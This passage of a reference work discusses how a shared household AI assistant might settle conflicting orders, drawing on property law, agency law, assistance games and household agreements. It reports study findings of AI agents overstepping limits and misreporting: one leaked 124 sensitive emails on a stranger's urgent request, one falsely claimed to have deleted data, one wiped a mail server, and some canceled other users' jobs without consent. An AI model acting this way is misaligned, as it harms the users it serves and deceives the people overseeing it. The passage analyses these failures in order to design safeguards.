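The other weak point is $p$. A confidence of 0.90 is useful only if the assistant is right nine times out of ten when it reports that figure. Hashimoto and colleagues don't treat their language model's scores as probabilities, which is one reason they use conformal prediction. A single household won't produce enough disputed door openings to check the figure, so the company would have to test it across many homes. Even then, the average would be a poor guide to how the assistant performs when someone is trying to fool it. If Dev plays a good recording of Ben's voice, the assistant may mistake him for Ben with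 99% confidence.

For the door, the assistant should ask for a PIN or a confirmation on the person's phone, however familiar the voice sounds. That makes the first step much safer but doesn't help with the second, because Ben would still know the PIN even if he had moved out last week.

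## Would another source of authority work better?

Suppose Ana and Ben are still together and have $2,000 in a joint bank account that either can draw on alone. Ana tells the assistant to spend $1,500 of it on a week at a lake house. Ben tells it to spend $1,500 on repairing the car. The account can't cover both, and the assistant can't decide between them just by knowing who is speaking and whose money it is.

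Property law settles who has a say in this dispute. The money belongs to Ana and Ben, so Mia's wish to see the lake counts only if one of them takes it up. Property law is less able to resolve the dispute between Ana and Ben. If they were married, lived in California and had earned the money there, either could spend it alone at a fair price, so the assistant would follow whichever order came first. Under Papinian's veto, the money would stay in the bank and nobody would fix the car. Agency law, a calculation of what would serve everyone, or an agreement that Ana and Ben write might work better.

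### Agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the American version, relying mostly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law. An agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

An agent's actual authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever the agent reasonably understands the request to include. The second part is implied authority. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss hands an employee a document at three in the afternoon and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employee sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. The boss never mentioned a price, but the request was urgent and FedEx is an ordinary choice,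 so the employee probably had implied authority to use it. If so, the boss has to cover the $150.

This test handles vague orders better than property law does. If Ana says only "Find us somewhere by a lake in July," and the family usually spends about $1,500 on a summer week, the assistant may reasonably look for something at that price but shouldn't book a $6,000 villa. The test also helps with the flooded kitchen. When Ana told the assistant to buy nothing, she hardly meant to forbid an emergency plumber, so it could probably book one at her expense if Ruth couldn't pay.

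An agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests first. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450, and it pays $350 when another seller has the identical model for $300. If it chose the more expensive seller because the agent's maker earns a commission there, it cheated the user despite staying within the budget. Desai and Riedl argue that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest doesn't rule this out. They would add loyalty, which would protect the joint account from the assistant's maker.

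### Why the analogy is weaker than it looks

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object that agency law assumes one principal and one agent. An AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product, and the user, who can't see most of what the others did. It can also be unclear which side of a deal the user is on. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper, gives the example of a traveler who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a cheap flight. The traveler may feel like the principal but is at best the third party, the customer the airline is dealing with. Ana may be in a similar position when she orders groceries through an assistant whose maker also sells them.

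Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents can't carry out an agent's duties, including loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which one AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data, such as bank details and medical records, after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. Another told a researcher it had deleted certain names that were still in its session. A third reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

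A human broker stays loyal partly because a disloyal one can lose money, a license or a reputation. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so the companies behind it would have to be held liable, and it is hard to prove which of them caused the harm.

Better models and permission checks outside the model could fix some of the failures in the tests, but the point about liability will last longer. That point is a strong reason not to trust an assistant as people trust a lawyer. It is a weaker objection to the test of implied authority, because an assistant can interpret "somewhere by a lake" sensibly even though no court could fine it. Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to software. They treat the law as a list of goals and look for technical ways to meet them, such as having the assistant explain an irreversible action before taking it.

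### When two principals disagree

Cheong and colleagues summarize the Restatement as allowing an agent to serve several principals only if they all give informed consent. Ana and Ben could both consent when they set up the assistant, and the app should probably ask them to. But their consent only allows the assistant to work for both of them. The assistant still can't obey both orders, so it can't be loyal to one of them without disappointing the other.

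The remaining duties offer some help, although this interpretation of them is the reference's own. An agent must tell a principal the facts that the principal would want to know, so the assistant should tell Ben about the lake house before it pays, even if Ana was planning a surprise.

An agent's authority also comes from the principal, so Ana can't give the assistant more authority than she has. If she needed Ben's signature to spend $1,500, she would still need it when she asked the assistant to spend the money. Whether she needs it depends on the contract with the bank, property law, or an agreement between her and Ben. Agency law explains how authority passes from Ana to the assistant, but another rule has to establish that she had that authority.

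### The case against literal obedience

Another approach starts from what people want, which may differ from what they order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modeled a person who gives orders to a robot. The two share a goal, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, and the person sometimes gives a bad order. The robot learns from the orders and may depart from them. Its autonomy advantage is

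$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{what the robot does}) - R(\text{what the person ordered})\right]$$

where $R$ is the value of an action to the person. A robot that always obeys has $\Delta = 0$, so it can never do better than the orders it gets. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on the best possible estimate of the person's wishes does at least as well on average. It does strictly better unless the person always gives the best order. If Ana has talked for weeks about swimming and then, half asleep, tells the assistant to book the lake house for January, an assistant that only obeys will book January.

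The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. For example, Ana might want the lake house in January because her sister will be there. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended that designers err on the side of obedience. In Ana's case, the assistant can ask her which month she meant.

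This model includes only one person. When Ana and Ben want different things, the assistant can't settle the conflict by inferring the real wish behind an order, because there are two people's wishes to consider.

### Adding up what everyone wants

In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose preferences it doesn't know at first. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people. The robot learns what each person wants and combines their preferences, for example by maximizing their total utility or by helping whoever would be worst off.

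The numbers below are invented. As in one of the paper's models, each person's values add up to 1, so that stronger feelings don't give anyone more weight.

| | Lake house | Car repair | Leave it in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The assistant should leave the money in the bank, which both find nearly as good as their favorite. But suppose Ana claims that only the lake house matters to her and gives it a value of 1. The lake house then wins with a score of 1.1. Ana gets 0.5 instead of 0.4, and Ben gets 0.1. If Ben exaggerates in the same way, the lake house and the car tie at 1, and a coin toss gives each of them 0.3 on average. Both have a reason to exaggerate, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had been honest.

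A cleverer formula generally won't remove the problem. Fickinger and colleagues applied a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to a robot that learns by watching people act. They considered procedures that involve no chance and give every person a best strategy whatever the others do. If people care much more about the robot's later decision than about what they do while it watches, any such procedure either allows only two possible outcomes or lets a single person choose. A vote between the lake house and the car allows only two outcomes, but two voters who disagree will tie.

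The second kind includes the rule that the owner decides. If the assistant obeys only Ana, neither she nor Ben gains anything by exaggerating. This is one of the better arguments for property rules, though it leaves Ben without a say. The theorem doesn't apply to the median rule for the thermostat because temperatures lie on a scale and people normally prefer settings closer to their favorite. Ana and Ben could also use the median rule to decide how much to spend on a vacation, but not to choose between a lake house and a car repair, which don't lie on a scale.

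Fickinger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is to make lying expensive. Each person first makes $T$ choices and lives with the results, and the robot then makes one decision for everyone. To hide her favorite, Ana would have to keep choosing things she likes less. Let $R$ be the value of her favorite and $g$ the gap between it and her second choice. If she chooses honestly less than a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, she loses more than $(1-\gamma)Tg$, and she can gain at most $R$ from the robot's decision. Such a strategy therefore can't pay once

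$$T > \frac{R}{(1-\gamma)\,g}$$

For Ana, $R = 0.5$ and $g = 0.1$. She would need more than ten turns, each as important as the final decision, to make sure that she reveals her favorite at least half the time. No couple will make more than ten $1,500 purchases each to prepare for a single purchase. Even then, the assistant would learn only that Ana likes the lake and Ben wants the car fixed, not that both would be almost as happy to save the money.

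In a sequel, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe a procedure that avoids Gibbard's result without limiting the choice to two outcomes or letting one person dictate. This procedure also has people act for their own benefit first, so it would be awkward for a single large purchase.

Later research hasn't produced a household assistant that does this calculation. Yang and colleagues supplied the ranking in their own tests and left the general problem of combining preferences to future work. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants often still organize memory, identity and authority around one user, even when a family shares the assistant.

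Someone would also have to decide whose wishes to include in the sum. If Mia's values count equally and she gives the lake house 0.9 and the bank 0.1, the lake house wins by 1.5 to 0.9, and an eight-year-old has decided how her parents spend their money. Property law avoids that result by excluding her.

### A household agreement

Ana and Ben could instead agree in advance on who decides what. No source sets out such an agreement for an AI assistant, so this reference offers its own example. Either of them may spend up to $200 at a time from the joint account. Ben decides about the car, Ana decides about travel, and anything else over $200 needs approval from both.

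This is clear and easy for the assistant to follow, but it doesn't resolve this case. The lake house counts as travel and the repair concerns the car, so both orders are authorized, but the account can cover only one. The agreement also needs a budget for each subject or an order of priority, such as repairs before vacations. A couple will probably discover most of these gaps only when a dispute arises. The assistant could help by testing a draft on a few invented disputes before they sign.

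The people who may write a term are those who could otherwise have objected to it. Ana and Ben set the terms for their joint account because it is their money, and the adults who live in the house set the terms for the heating, whoever bought the thermostat. Ana and Ben can't agree between themselves to waive the privacy of Dev's conversations. Each person should confirm the terms on their own phone, because someone who is afraid of a partner may agree to anything in front of that partner. This doesn't prevent pressure, but it gives the person a chance to say no in private.

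Changing the agreement is harder than writing it. Desai and Riedl explain that in agency law, a principal can end an agent's authority. If Ana could cancel any term immediately, the first serious quarrel would end the agreement. If every change needed both signatures, whoever had the better deal could keep it forever. For example, Ben might agree to let Ana control large purchases while he has a salary, then regret it after giving up his job to look after Mia. A reasonable compromise would let either of them end a term with 30 days' notice. Permission to use the cameras, locks and microphone remotely should be easier to withdraw, because a month is too long for someone who is being watched.

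When the agreement doesn't cover a request, property law can supply the default for money and things. The assistant shouldn't spend a large amount from the joint account until both owners confirm, because they can still spend the money tomorrow if it stays in the bank. This is stricter than the California rule for spouses, but it binds only the assistant. Ana can still pay for the lake house herself through her banking app, but Ben gets a warning and some time to talk to her.

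### A separate assistant for each person

The family could also stop sharing an assistant. If Ana and Ben each had their own, each assistant would have one principal, and nobody would need to rank Ana and Ben. Ben could talk to his about depression without worrying that Ana might hear the recording.

Even if each person in a household had their own assistant, they would still share the bank account. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI agents that work for different people, explains that agents serving one person can refer any conflict to that person, but when agents serve people who are independent of each other, nobody has the authority to make the final decision.

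*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well separate agents cope with this, using 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource and compromise was possible. In some runs, one agent served all the users. In others, each user had their own agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another. The tests covered up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and usually ran each scenario 20 times for each arrangement.

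The table gives the results for the two Claude models in three of the four settings, with messaging allowed. For the computing budget and the software release, the figures are the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, they measure how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
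|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

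The fourth setting is the closest to a family. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people placed a food order with a spending cap or split the cost of a booking, and one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order got a message about the request, but in only 47% to 67% did it have the request in view when it committed. It often checked out before reading its messages.

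Putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% succeeded with no change and 47.4% succeeded with one agent in charge. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. For a couple with two assistants, this suggests that whose assistant pays matters less than whether that assistant has heard from the other person.

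An AI system should hear from the person directly rather than rely on another agent's report. In over half of the Claude teams' runs, at least one agent made a claim about somebody that its information didn't support, according to Opus 5, which judged the transcripts of both its own teams and Sonnet 5's. If Ana's assistant reports that Ben is happy with the lake house, the bank's app should still ask Ben.

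These results don't show that couples should share one assistant. The smallest groups had four users, and two assistants may coordinate better than sixteen. Better instructions also helped a good deal, raising the Opus 5 teams in the clinic to 95.3%, well above the single agent, which didn't have those instructions. The single agent could also see everyone's requests, which helps with a food order but is a drawback when a request is private. Ana and Ben could each keep a private assistant and give both assistants the same spending rules for the joint account.

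The last column of the table shows what each approach would do with the $1,500.

| Source of authority | What it settles | What the assistant needs to know | The $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Who has a say, and who decides if there is one owner | Who owns the money, and which rule applies to co-owners | The first order wins, or the money stays in the bank |
| Agency law | How to read a vague order, and whom to keep informed | Who the principals are, and what each could do alone | Tell both, then use another rule to choose |
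| Everyone's interests | Which option is best overall | How much each option matters to each person, and whose wishes count | Leave it in the bank, if both are honest |
| Household agreement | Whatever its terms cover | The current terms, and who agreed to them | Repair the car, if repairs come first |
| Separate assistants | Whom each assistant obeys | What the other person has asked for | Still undecided until Ana and Ben agree or adopt a shared rule |
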